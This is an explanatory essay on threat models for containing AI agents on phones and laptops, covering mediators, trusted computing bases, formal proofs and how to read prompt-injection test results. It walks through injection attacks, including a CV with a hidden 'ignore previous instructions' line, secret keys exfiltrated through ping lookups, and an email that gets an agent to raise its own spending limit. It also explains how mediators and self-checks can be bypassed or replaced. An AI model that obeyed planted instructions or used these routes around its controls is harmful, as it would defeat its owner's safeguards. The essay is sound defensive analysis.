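# Threat models for containing AI agents on personal devices: what a defence can claim to withstand and where its guarantees end

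## AI agents on personal devices and the parts of a threat model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. On a phone or laptop, an agent can read its owner's mail, search files, fill in forms and spend money, so anyone who gains influence over the agent gains some of those powers. In a threat model, a device's designers state what they want to protect, which attackers they assume, which parts they trust and what they leave out of scope. Calling an agent "secure" means little without a threat model, because a defence that holds against a malicious email may do nothing against someone who steals the phone and takes it to a laboratory.

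Some AI agents with phone apps run on remote machines. According to Grush (2026), in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Duet runs on its own virtual machine and keeps working when the phone is off. Parts of Google's Gemini are much more deeply integrated into Android, where they can read notifications, emails and screenshots. This difference determines which machines a threat model has to cover. An agent on a remote virtual machine depends on the provider's computers as well as the phone, while an agent built into the phone depends much more on the phone's operating system.

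### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Its example is a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The request first reaches a gateway, which filters who may talk to the agent. The runtime, which is the software around the model, then combines the request, the chat history, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools into one long text and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a query to a weather service, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

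The model proposes actions in text and ordinary software carries them out, so the model never touches a file or an account directly. How much harm a bad proposal can do depends on that software. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run a tool call inside a container, a walled-off environment with a restricted view of the machine. It can also run the call directly on the computer's command line, where, as *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) notes, the call has full access to files and processes. The agent therefore has more authority on the command line than in a container, even if the model's output is identical. Authority means everything an agent or plug-in is technically able to do, whether or not the user wants it done.

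Android is getting several ways for agents to act in apps. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes functions that an app offers to agents on the phone, similar functions that the app's maker offers from its own server, and a forthcoming interface that lets the preinstalled assistant operate an app's screen. In one of Google's examples of the on-device functions, a user asks an agent to find a recipe in a friend's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the mail app's search function, picks out the ingredients and calls a function in the shopping app. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, Android grants the permission to call other apps' functions only to authorised system assistants.

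Plug-ins are third-party code or services that an agent can call to extend what it can do. The term here includes both tools and skills. A tool is a program with defined inputs, such as one that sends an email. A skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal using tools, though it can include its own programs. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses a skill's tool calls at run time instead of following a fixed sequence of steps, so one skill can lead to different actions on different days. This makes a skill hard to vet by reading it. There are also many skills to vet. ClawHub, OpenClaw's open marketplace, had passed 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents.

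An automation service starts agent actions without a new request from the user, either on a schedule, such as at seven each morning, or in response to an event, such as a message from another service. Google states in *Android’s Agentic Future* that Gemini begins automating a task only when the user tells it to, but the company also describes features that work in the background. Grush mentions routines such as a weekly recap sent automatically to a manager. For security, the main change is that the agent may act when nobody is looking at the screen.

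### Prompt injection

The runtime gives the model its owner's request and the contents of other people's documents in the same stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent then follows them.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter asks a model to assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command.

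Databases have a related weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing queries that keep commands and data apart, because a database engine handles the two differently. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model.

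If an agent wrongly approves a CV, somebody wastes an hour on an interview. An agent with more authority can do more harm. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, a support page for Windows, lists data theft and malware installation among the possible results when text planted in a document or on the screen overrides an agent's instructions.

### The layers of a device

A phone or laptop is a stack of layers, each relying on the ones below it. The bottom layer is the chip and the first code it runs when it powers up. On Apple devices this code is the Boot ROM, which is laid down when the chip is manufactured and cannot be changed afterwards, according to Apple's *Hardware security overview*. A device's root of trust is the hardware, first boot code and keys that it cannot check and must assume to be correct. Code that is already running can check software that loads later, but nothing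 runs early enough to check the root.

Many devices also have hardware reserved for protecting secrets. Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate component on the chip, with its own boot code, that protects encryption keys and evaluates fingerprint and face data. It can pass a key to the encryption hardware without exposing it to the main processor or the operating system. Other devices use a trusted execution environment, a processor area whose memory the ordinary operating system is not supposed to read or change. Secure hardware can also support attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software the device is running.

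The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs directly above the hardware. It controls access to memory, files and the network, and keeps apps isolated from one another. The apps run above the kernel.

The agent belongs in the layer above the apps, but it fits there awkwardly. Most apps need little beyond their own data, while an agent is useful because it can reach everything else. Operating system makers have started to restrict that access. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate user account and a contained workspace for agents, and Google says that Gemini can access only the apps its user allows. Plug-ins form the top layer, and their developers may be unknown to both the device's maker and its owner.

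Damage to one layer of this stack spreads easily to the layers above it. Whoever controls the kernel can read or alter what an app does, however carefully its developer wrote it. The separations between layers are meant to stop damage from spreading downward. A separation counts as a security boundary only if its maker promises to defend and repair it, and some apparent separations barely exist. Pirch and colleagues found that in many agents of the OpenClaw type, the model, the tools, the agent's memory and its file access all share a single trust domain within one application. A fault in such an agent or one of its plug-ins therefore exposes both, even though a diagram may show them as separate boxes.

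### A payment example

An assistant on a phone might read its owner's mail, use a third-party calendar plug-in, and run a task that an automation service starts each morning. It might also be able to propose payments from the owner's bank account.

The assistant cannot make those payments without going through a mediator, a trusted component outside the agent that checks every action before it takes effect. Security engineers also call this a reference monitor, and they traditionally require that attackers cannot tamper with it, that no action can bypass it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse thoroughly. The mediator on this phone lets the assistant spend up to 50 euros a day in total without asking the user. Payments beyond that total need the user's approval, signed with a key in the phone's secure hardware. Either the mediator or the bank could check the signature, and the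 choice matters if the phone's operating system may be compromised.

The bank itself accepts at most 1,000 euros a day from the device. It tracks the daily total on its own computers, so the limit does not depend on any software on the phone.

*I-HITL* (2026), a proposal for proving that a human stands behind a message, involves nearly the same parties. A human can reach a service only through a computing platform that runs an AI agent, and the service needs a way to tell whether the human was responsible for what it received. The proposal assumes that an attacker may control the whole platform, so it adds a trusted entity, which could be secure hardware attached to the platform, a separate device that the person carries, or a bank branch. It also allows for a dishonest human, such as a bank customer who approves something and later blames the agent.

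### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for this phone has to begin with what needs protecting. Ross Anderson observes in his textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020) that many systems fail because their designers protect the wrong things. Money is an obvious asset to protect, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, lists many others, including prompts, retrieved documents, conversation history, login credentials, the inputs and outputs of tools, and messages between agents. The threat model must state a property for each, meaning what must remain true of it. For the payment example, the property might be that no more than 50 euros a day leaves the account without the user's approval. An assistant that forwarded the entire mailbox to a stranger would not violate this property, so if the owner cares about the mail, the designers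 have to state a second property for it.

The next part of a threat model is the adversary class, the set of attackers a claim covers, defined by what they can read, change and run, and with how much effort. Without such a limit, no test could support the claim. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) lists the attackers that Android's designers consider. Some have physical access to the phone, and it matters whether the phone is off, locked, or unlocked in the hands of someone such as an abusive partner. Others control the network, get their own code running on the device, or send it hostile content. The list predates today's agents, so the attackers who send hostile content exploit bugs in the software that processes it or misuse identifiers such as phone numbers. Prompt injection doesn't require a bug in that software, because the agent only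 has to read the hostile content.

Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows an agent's source code and default settings and can reach the agent through messages, websites, files or skills, but has no direct access to the machine. In the payment example, a comparable class of attackers would include anyone who can email the owner and anyone who controls the calendar plug-in, but not someone who already controls the kernel.

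The trusted computing base is the hardware and software whose failure can break the guarantee. For the 50-euro promise, it contains the mediator, the kernel that stops other programs from tampering with the mediator, the boot code that loads the kernel, and the secure hardware that holds the approval key. Published threat models differ on whether the language model belongs on this list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and its standing instructions, whereas Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted. I think specifying the promise resolves much of the disagreement.

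A spending cap can hold even when the model proposes nonsense, because the mediator blocks any payment that would exceed it. A guarantee that the assistant will pay the right invoice depends on the model's judgement, so the model becomes part of the trusted computing base.

The last part of a threat model is its list of exclusions. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, assumes an attacker who controls inputs and supplies compromised tools, but excludes physical attacks, compromise of the host's kernel, and side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use, for example. The hardware protection surveyed in *When Agents Handle Secrets* does not prevent prompt injection, and the paper lists invasive attacks, which open the chip package to probe or alter the circuit, as a remaining risk. Combining the two defences would still give no guarantee against invasive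 attacks. Excluding an attack does not make it less likely, and only tells the owner that the guarantee does not cover it.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In a threat model, a trusted part is one that the guarantee relies on, and a trustworthy part is one that deserves that reliance. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, treats trust as a belief or confidence that something will behave as expected, and NIST defines trustworthiness as being worthy of that trust. A kernel with an undiscovered flaw is still trusted, because everything above it depends on it. Schneier (2025) argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* that the promise of personal assistants rests on trusting systems that nobody has made trustworthy.

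Designers can narrow the gap by gathering evidence that a trusted part works, or by removing the need to trust it. The mediator removes the need to trust the calendar plug-in, so the 50-euro promise should hold whether or not the plug-in's author is honest.

Some parts of a system are neither fully trusted nor fully untrusted. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions as they happen, classes both the code inside tools and the human approver as partially trusted. A mediator can control which tool an agent calls and with what inputs, but not what the tool then does. Similarly, a phone can hold a 400-euro payment until its owner approves it, but it cannot stop somebody from talking the owner into approving it.

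## Why a guarantee needs a bounded attacker, and what a test of it shows

The parts of a threat model fit together into one conditional statement:

> If the assumptions H hold, then for every adversary A in the class C, the system running with A keeps the property P.

In the payment example, P is the daily limit of 50 euros on unapproved payments. C contains anyone who can email the owner or controls the calendar plug-in. The designers should assume that these people can make the language model propose any payment. H is the assumption that the trusted computing base, from the mediator down to the secure hardware, works as specified.

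The words "for every" are demanding because they cover attackers nobody has met and methods nobody has thought of. They also force the designers to limit C. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that formal security properties typically cover all possible attackers within a computational limit. Without that limit, an attacker could try every possible signing key until one worked and then forge the user's approval. C therefore has to limit effort as well as access, and certification schemes do this by scoring the time, skill and equipment an attack takes. The limit on effort also has to be high. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as computationally hard to break if a cluster of graphics processors could beat it in 24 hours.

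Many guarantees also have to allow for luck. A thief who makes ten different guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so designers can promise at most that no attacker limited to ten guesses has a better chance. The mechanism that blocks the eleventh guess then becomes part of H.

Some recent agent designs come with theorems of this form. *Trident* (2026), which uses three language models and a mediator, has one theorem stating that the actions open to the agent at any step lie within the permissions granted for the task, which in turn lie within a fixed root policy. Another theorem limits how far hostile content can steer the agent. All possible variations of that content can together produce at most 2ᵇ different observable courses of action, where b is a budget that stays the same across the runs compared. If b were 3, the limit would be eight, however many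 malicious web pages existed. Both theorems depend on five assumptions, including that no action bypasses the mediator and that tools describe themselves accurately.

*PerMIT* (2026) offers machine-checked theorems about what an agent stores in its long-term memory. Its attacker controls the output of every tool and everything the user pastes in, but not what the user types. The device must therefore distinguish typed text from pasted text, and the input channel that does this is part of the trusted computing base.

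### What refutes the claim

A single adversary in C who breaks P while H holds refutes the claim, however many attacks the system has survived before. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack that shows how simple such a break can be. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown internet domains, but it ran ping, a command that checks whether another machine responds, without approval. An attacker could hide a prompt in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and then run ping. To find the other machine, the computer had to look up its address, and the lookup carried the secret to the attacker's server. This one case would have refuted a claim that, even when attackers could plant text in files,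 no data would reach an unknown domain without approval.

Many harmful events could cost the owner money without disproving the 50-euro claim. A thief who extracts the approval key in a laboratory is outside C. An attacker who already controls the kernel makes H false. If the assistant pays 40 euros to the wrong plumber, P still holds because the payment is below the cap. *AgentKernel* treats a poor decision that complies with the policy as a problem of reliability, not security. *PerMIT* similarly excludes mix-ups between values that the user typed or endorsed.

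Designers could use H to excuse any failure. If H assumes that the mediator works correctly, and "correctly" just means that it never lets through more than 50 unapproved euros, then any theft above that limit makes H false, and nothing can refute the claim. Designers can avoid this by wording H so that somebody can check it without waiting for a theft, for instance by naming the exact versions of the mediator and kernel and requiring that nobody has modified them. A theft that exploits a bug in the mediator would then refute the claim. How much to assume also depends on who is making the claim. A researcher who proposes a new mediator can reasonably assume a correct kernel, but a phone maker ships the kernel too and should answer for its bugs. Microsoft, for example, publishes a list of the boundaries it commits to repairing.

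### When attackers can replace the trusted parts

If C includes attackers who can replace the mediator, the 50-euro promise fails, because an attacker can install a version that approves everything and the rest of the phone will carry out the payments. The same is true of any property that only the replaceable parts enforce and that the remaining parts are physically able to violate. Only trivial properties survive, such as the phone making no payments while it has no power.

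Even designs that assume a very powerful attacker limit what it can do. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) treats the language model as a superhuman adversary, but this adversary cannot alter the program that verifies its actions or the rules that the program applies.

Adding a self-check to the mediator does not help, because an attacker who replaces the mediator also replaces the check. For example, the mediator could compute a fingerprint of its own code at start-up and run only if the fingerprint had not changed, but the attacker's version can store the old fingerprint and present it on request. A check is only informative if it runs somewhere the attacker cannot reach, such as in hardware that verifies the operating system as it loads. That hardware then has to be in H.

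An attacker may not need to break in if the policy lets the agent change the trusted parts. If the assistant may edit the settings file that contains the payment limit of 50, a malicious email could get it to raise the limit to 5,000, and later payments up to that amount would comply with the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore excludes from its guarantee any policy that allows actions that could compromise the trusted computing base, including changes to the policy itself.

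Limits enforced outside the phone still hold when everything on the phone has failed, because they depend on different assumptions. The bank's limit of 1,000 euros a day is the P of a separate claim whose H concerns only the bank's systems, so C can include someone who has replaced every program on the phone. The guarantee is much weaker, though, since a thief who went unnoticed for 30 days could take 30,000 euros.

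### Claims that are true and useless

Shrinking C makes a claim easier to defend, but designers can shrink it so far that the claim is no longer useful. A filter that blocks the 500 strings on a published list of prompt injections is perfectly secure against attackers who send only those strings, but that guarantee doesn't help anyone whose attackers can rephrase them.

DFC was a candidate cipher in NIST's contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, and its designers offered "provable" security. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, they had proved that one component made DFC secure against some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model. Other cryptographers then devised attacks outside that model and applied them to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's submitters conceded that "provable security is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", although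 they maintained that it added value. The proof could therefore be correct without settling whether anyone should use the cipher.

An assumption can weaken a claim as much as a small class can. If H includes "the model never follows an instruction hidden in an email", a guarantee against malicious email is worth very little. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* makes a more reasonable assumption, that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants, but its guarantee still depends heavily on it. The guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Users give agents their tasks in ordinary language, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking that a formal policy captures their intentions as an open research problem. The 50-euro cap avoids most of this difficulty because it is a number, but a rule such as "only pay bills I would want to pay"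 avoids none of it.

The set of attackers C should at least include the people who can already reach the device. An assistant that reads incoming mail takes input from anyone who knows the address, so a security claim that excludes hostile email leaves out the most obvious attacker.

### Herley on claims that nothing can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) worked out which security claims can be corrected by evidence. He starts from the fact that people can see a system is insecure when an attack succeeds, but can never observe that it is secure, because the attack that defeats it may not have happened yet.

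Nobody can observe that an agent is secure, so no observation can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. For example, to refute the claim "an agent is insecure unless its owner approves every action", somebody would have to show that an agent is secure without those approvals. Ten years without an incident would not show this, since the incident could come in year eleven. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the rule that such passwords are unsafe.

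The weaker claim that "this measure improves security" is still untestable if its supporters won't say what would be observably better. If users with and without the measure fare equally well, supporters can reply that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. They can also reply that attackers currently have easier options, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Any of these replies may be correct, but accepting all of them in advance means that no result could show the claim to be wrong. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. The claim then fails if those conditions hold and the difference does not appear.

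One successful attack refutes the claim that a set of measures is enough to prevent an outcome. The formula at the start of this section, that H is enough to protect P against C, is such a claim.

A claim about unlimited attackers can still be tested. For example, "Nobody can ever make this phone pay out more than 50 euros without approval" is false, because anyone who replaces the mediator can do it. Herley's argument applies to claims whose conditions can be stretched to fit any result, such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". If the phone survives an attack, a critic can say that the attacker was not motivated enough, and if it fails, the maker can say that no product withstands an attacker so determined. Bounding C precisely rules out both excuses.

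The assumptions behind a security proof likewise differ in whether observation can prove them wrong. A successful attack can refute an assumption about what attackers cannot do, such as forge a signature. No observation can show that an assumption about what attackers can do, such as obtain a file of scrambled passwords, is too pessimistic. For example, the designers of the payment phone assume that the calendar plug-in may be hostile, and years of good behaviour by its author would not show that they could safely drop the precaution.

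Herley's main worry is that precautions therefore accumulate, because people can always cite new attacks to justify adding a measure but can never cite evidence to justify removing one. He cites a calculation that a person with 100 accounts who followed the advice to use a different 40-bit password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits. Unique passwords are sufficient to stop a breach at one account from spreading to the others, but security advisers had treated them as necessary. It would be easy to make the same mistake with agents' approval prompts, each of which may be defensible alone even though no owner could read them all carefully.

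None of this depends on Karl Popper's view that falsifiability separates science from non-science. Herley takes no side on that view, which is probably wise, since *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot) found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security research.

### Real attackers ignore scope statements

A practical reader may object that care over C is beside the point, because criminals use whatever works, whether or not a threat model covers it. Herley himself describes attackers who "step outside" the designers' model.

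That is true, but adding laboratory attacks to C without changing the phone would make a true claim false and leave the thief as capable as before. The scope statement helps people make decisions. An owner who knows that the 50-euro promise does not cover a compromised kernel can keep less money in the account or ask the bank for a lower limit. A tester can tell which successful attacks refute the claim, and a designer can see where a second limit with different assumptions would help most.

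The objection does apply to designers who pick C to suit their defence. They need evidence about who attacks phones like this one and how, and a successful attack from outside C is some of the best evidence available. Such an attack may show that the old claim was not worth making, though it does not refute that claim.

### What a clean test shows

A hard limit such as the spending cap either can be bypassed or it can't. Many other properties that owners care about depend on the model's judgement, and testers can only measure how often attacks on those properties succeed. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger, all drawn from the same pool of attacks, and every attempt fails.

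If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can report a 95% upper bound of about 1% per attempt. After n attempts with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n. The 95% describes the method's reliability, because a true rate above 1% would produce 300 failures in a row less than one time in twenty. The test cannot distinguish a true rate of zero from one of half a percent.

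Emails take almost no effort to send, so an attacker can make many attempts. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. To hold that overall chance to 1%, the designers would need a rate of about 0.01% per attempt, and they would need about 30,000 clean trials to support that figure at the same level of confidence.

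The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 5, including attacks on 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, or 2,800 in total. When the model used extended thinking and had no additional safeguards, about 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario.

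The average success rate of 0.54% describes none of the 14 scenarios. In the weak scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker with 100 attempts would almost always succeed at least once. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had an independent 0.54% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 42% of the time. With the same number of attempts, an attacker facing a random scenario from the 14 would succeed about 7% of the time, while one who could choose the scenario, as real attackers often can, would be nearly certain to succeed.

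The same caution applies to perfect scores. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards switched on, which screen incoming content for injected instructions and block dangerous actions. This would give an upper bound of about 0.2% per attempt if the 1,290 attempts were independent, but the results without safeguards suggest that they are not. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 40 scenarios, but the successes fell in only 11. It is therefore safer to count scenarios. Zero out of 129 gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts, provided the scenarios are like the ones Anthropic selected.

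### Attackers who adapt

Statistical bounds apply to the pool of attacks the testers drew from. The formula covers every adversary in C, and an adversary looks for an attack that works instead of drawing one at random.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini and two other models, successes began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a successful strategy. If so, a tester who stopped at 3,000 attempts would have reported a rate that was accurate up to that point but too low for later attempts.

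The problem is worse for defences tested only against old attacks. Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and the attacker's preparation varies across its own tests. In the computer-use tests, the attacking program had optimised its attacks against the test scenarios themselves. In the coding tests, it had developed its methods on earlier models before applying them to Opus 5. Another benchmark reuses 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition against various models, chosen because they transferred well between models. On that benchmark, Anthropic estimates that an attacker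 has a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. In September 2026, Anthropic called a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on the same benchmark. That result is evidence of progress against those attacks, but much weaker evidence of how Mythos 5.1 would withstand someone who spent a month developing attacks against it.

Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, since most real attackers do not know exactly how their target is set up and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. This is plausible for a stranger sending emails, but less so for an attacker who can install the same assistant on their own phone and practise there undetected.

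### What a proof adds and still presupposes

Testing can refute a "for every" claim, but it can establish one only when the testers can try every possible input. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a small kernel whose developers proved that its C code behaves as its specification requires. They note that the proofs also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

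For the payment phone, such a proof would change what H has to contain. The designers currently assume that the kernel stops other programs from altering the mediator. If the mediator ran on seL4, in one of the configurations that the proofs cover, they could replace that broad assumption with the narrower ones that seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
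- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The code that manages the processor's caches and its stored memory addresses is correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel properly and leave it in a consistent initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.

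The developers see this list as an advantage because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. The list can also shrink. The original 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions, was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. One part of the proof is less certain than the rest because the developers had to work out by hand which conditions make it safe to reason about the kernel's own use of virtual memory, and they acknowledge that they could have missed one.

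The C compiler CompCert shows what happens when assumptions of this kind fail. *The HACMS program*, a paper on a US military research programme in formal methods, recounts that the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. Some were in CompCert, even though its developers had proved it correct. These were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. In the middle of the compiler, which the proof did cover, Regehr's team used six years of processor time and found none of the errors it had found in every other compiler. The random testing had found the places where the proof's assumptions were wrong, and designers who have a proof can aim their tests at H in the same way.

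seL4's proof that secrets do not leak needs one more assumption, that the model of the hardware captures every channel through which information could escape. The developers know that this is false, because the proof does not cover timing. An attacker who infers a secret from how long an operation takes is outside the claim, even if every line of the kernel is correct.

The proof also covers only the kernel. It would help to keep a hostile calendar plug-in from altering the mediator, but it would not reveal that someone had typed 500 instead of 50 into the mediator's settings.

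## When the assistant itself is compromised

The 50-euro promise assumes that an attacker can make the language model propose any payment. Some attackers can do less and others more, so a claim to withstand "a compromised assistant" means little until the designers say how much of the assistant the attacker controls.

### Degrees of compromise

The weakest attacker can only place text in front of the model. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), this attacker controls "content, not code": they may write an email, web page or support ticket that the agent reads, but they cannot change the agent's software, tools or policy. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) also includes in that content false facts and forged permissions that an attacker planted in the agent's memory during an earlier session. A defence against these attackers may assume that the runtime works as written and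 that the model is still trying to help its owner. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls such an agent "honest but vulnerable".

A stronger attacker chooses everything the model outputs. Designers who plan for this don't need to explain how the attacker gained control, because their defence doesn't rely on the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* assumes that prompt injection works and examines whether the software around the model would then carry out a harmful call, such as one that redirects a payout to the attacker's account. The defence may still assume that the runtime is intact and that the model can reach tools only through it, but it can't rely on the model's safety training or standing instructions.

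An attacker who runs arbitrary code in the agent's process doesn't need the model. They can rewrite the runtime, read any password in the process's memory and remove any safety check that runs there. The defence can then rely only on the kernel that isolates the process and a mediator running outside it. Some agents give this power to anyone who controls the model's outputs. If OpenClaw runs tool calls directly on the computer's command line, the attacker can have the model output a program and OpenClaw will run it.

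Finally, an attacker may control the model's provider or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. *SoK* includes an attacker who poisons a saved copy of the weights, but many defences exclude this case. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which defends agents against malicious tools, assumes that nobody has compromised the weights or the machines that serve the model.

The 50-euro promise does not need that exclusion, because the mediator is designed to handle any model output, whether it results from an email or from the provider. The owner's secrets are much harder to protect from the provider. A phone that uses a remote model sends it the owner's mail as part of normal operation, so a malicious provider can keep a copy. A mediator that checks only the agent's tool calls cannot prevent this. However, an attacker who controls the provider cannot necessarily run code on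 the phone. A threat model should therefore state separately whether it covers a malicious provider and whether it covers malicious code in the agent's process.

### What the mediator does

Once designers stop trusting the model, the mediator has to enforce the guarantee. Suppose the assistant has already spent 25 euros today and requests a payment of 20 more to a plumber.

1. The assistant sends the mediator a structured request that names the operation, the recipient and the amount. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* also attaches the identities of the user and the agent, the time, and a history of the session.
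2. The mediator checks the request against its policy. The new total would be 45 euros, so it allows the payment. A mediator that follows AARM can also deny a request, modify it, ask a human, or defer it until more information is available.
3. The mediator makes the payment itself, using bank credentials that the assistant never sees.
4. The mediator records the request, its decision and the result. AARM recommends that each entry in the session log contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, so that anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.

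The mediator can follow these steps and still fail if it gets the timing wrong. If the assistant sends two 20-euro requests at once and the mediator checks both against the old total of 25, it will approve both and the day's spending will reach 65 euros. The mediator therefore has to add each payment to the total before it sends the money, and subtract it if the payment fails. It also has to send exactly the request it checked, so that the assistant can't change the recipient after the check.

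### The three classical requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set out the three traditional requirements for a mediator. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel was most worried about a malicious user who was authorised to log in and run programs, which is close to the position of a hijacked assistant. The panel proposed a reference monitor that would check every attempt a program made to use data, devices or other programs.

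The mechanism must be tamper-proof and always invoked. If the system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other requirements too. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since penetration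 testers had broken into it several times.

An agent can fail in the same ways. An assistant that can operate a browser in which its owner is logged in to the bank can make payments without going through the mediator. If the mediator runs as a library inside the agent's process, an attacker who runs code there can tamper with it. The requirement that the mediator be small enough to analyse completely is probably the hardest for current designs to meet. Adding up payments and comparing the total with a limit of 50 takes very little code, but a mediator that asks another language model whether a payment looks reasonable depends on billions of parameters that nobody can analyse completely.

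A mediator that meets all three requirements still depends on other parts of the system. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that the equipment and communication lines are protected, and that the hardware works.

### Parallax, AgenticOS and AARM

Three designs from 2026 all refuse to trust the model, but they differ in what they trust instead.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes no assumptions about the model's training or its willingness to refuse. Parallax splits the agent into two processes. One runs the conversation with the model and has no access to files or the command line. It can communicate only with the model's provider and with the other process, called the engine, which checks each proposed action and carries it out. Fokou trusts the engine completely and acknowledges that compromising it defeats the whole design.

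The engine checks actions in up to four stages. It starts with fixed rules, such as one that forbids reading the folder that holds login keys. It then applies patterns for known attacks and a small trained classifier. A separate language model, given only the proposed action and not the conversation, judges some of the remaining cases, and a human decides those that are still unclear. An error at any stage blocks the action. Fokou requires the separate language model to differ from the agent's own, but the same company could provide both. A malicious provider would then control both the proposal and part of the check.

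*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that an attacker can run arbitrary code in the agent's process, and it limits the functions that code can call. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest listing the documents, web domains and operations that its task needs. The system then builds an environment containing only the matching functions, so an agent that declared no network use has no network functions to call. A gateway outside the process holds the passwords and keys.

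AgenticOS trusts a small kernel, the processor's isolation features, cryptography, the manifests and human approvals. Trusting the manifests is a demanding assumption, because an agent whose manifest requests the owner's mail and permission to upload files will get both. Someone other than the agent therefore has to review the requests. Zhao and colleagues accept that no program can determine the purpose of arbitrary code in every case, so an agent may declare one task and attempt another.

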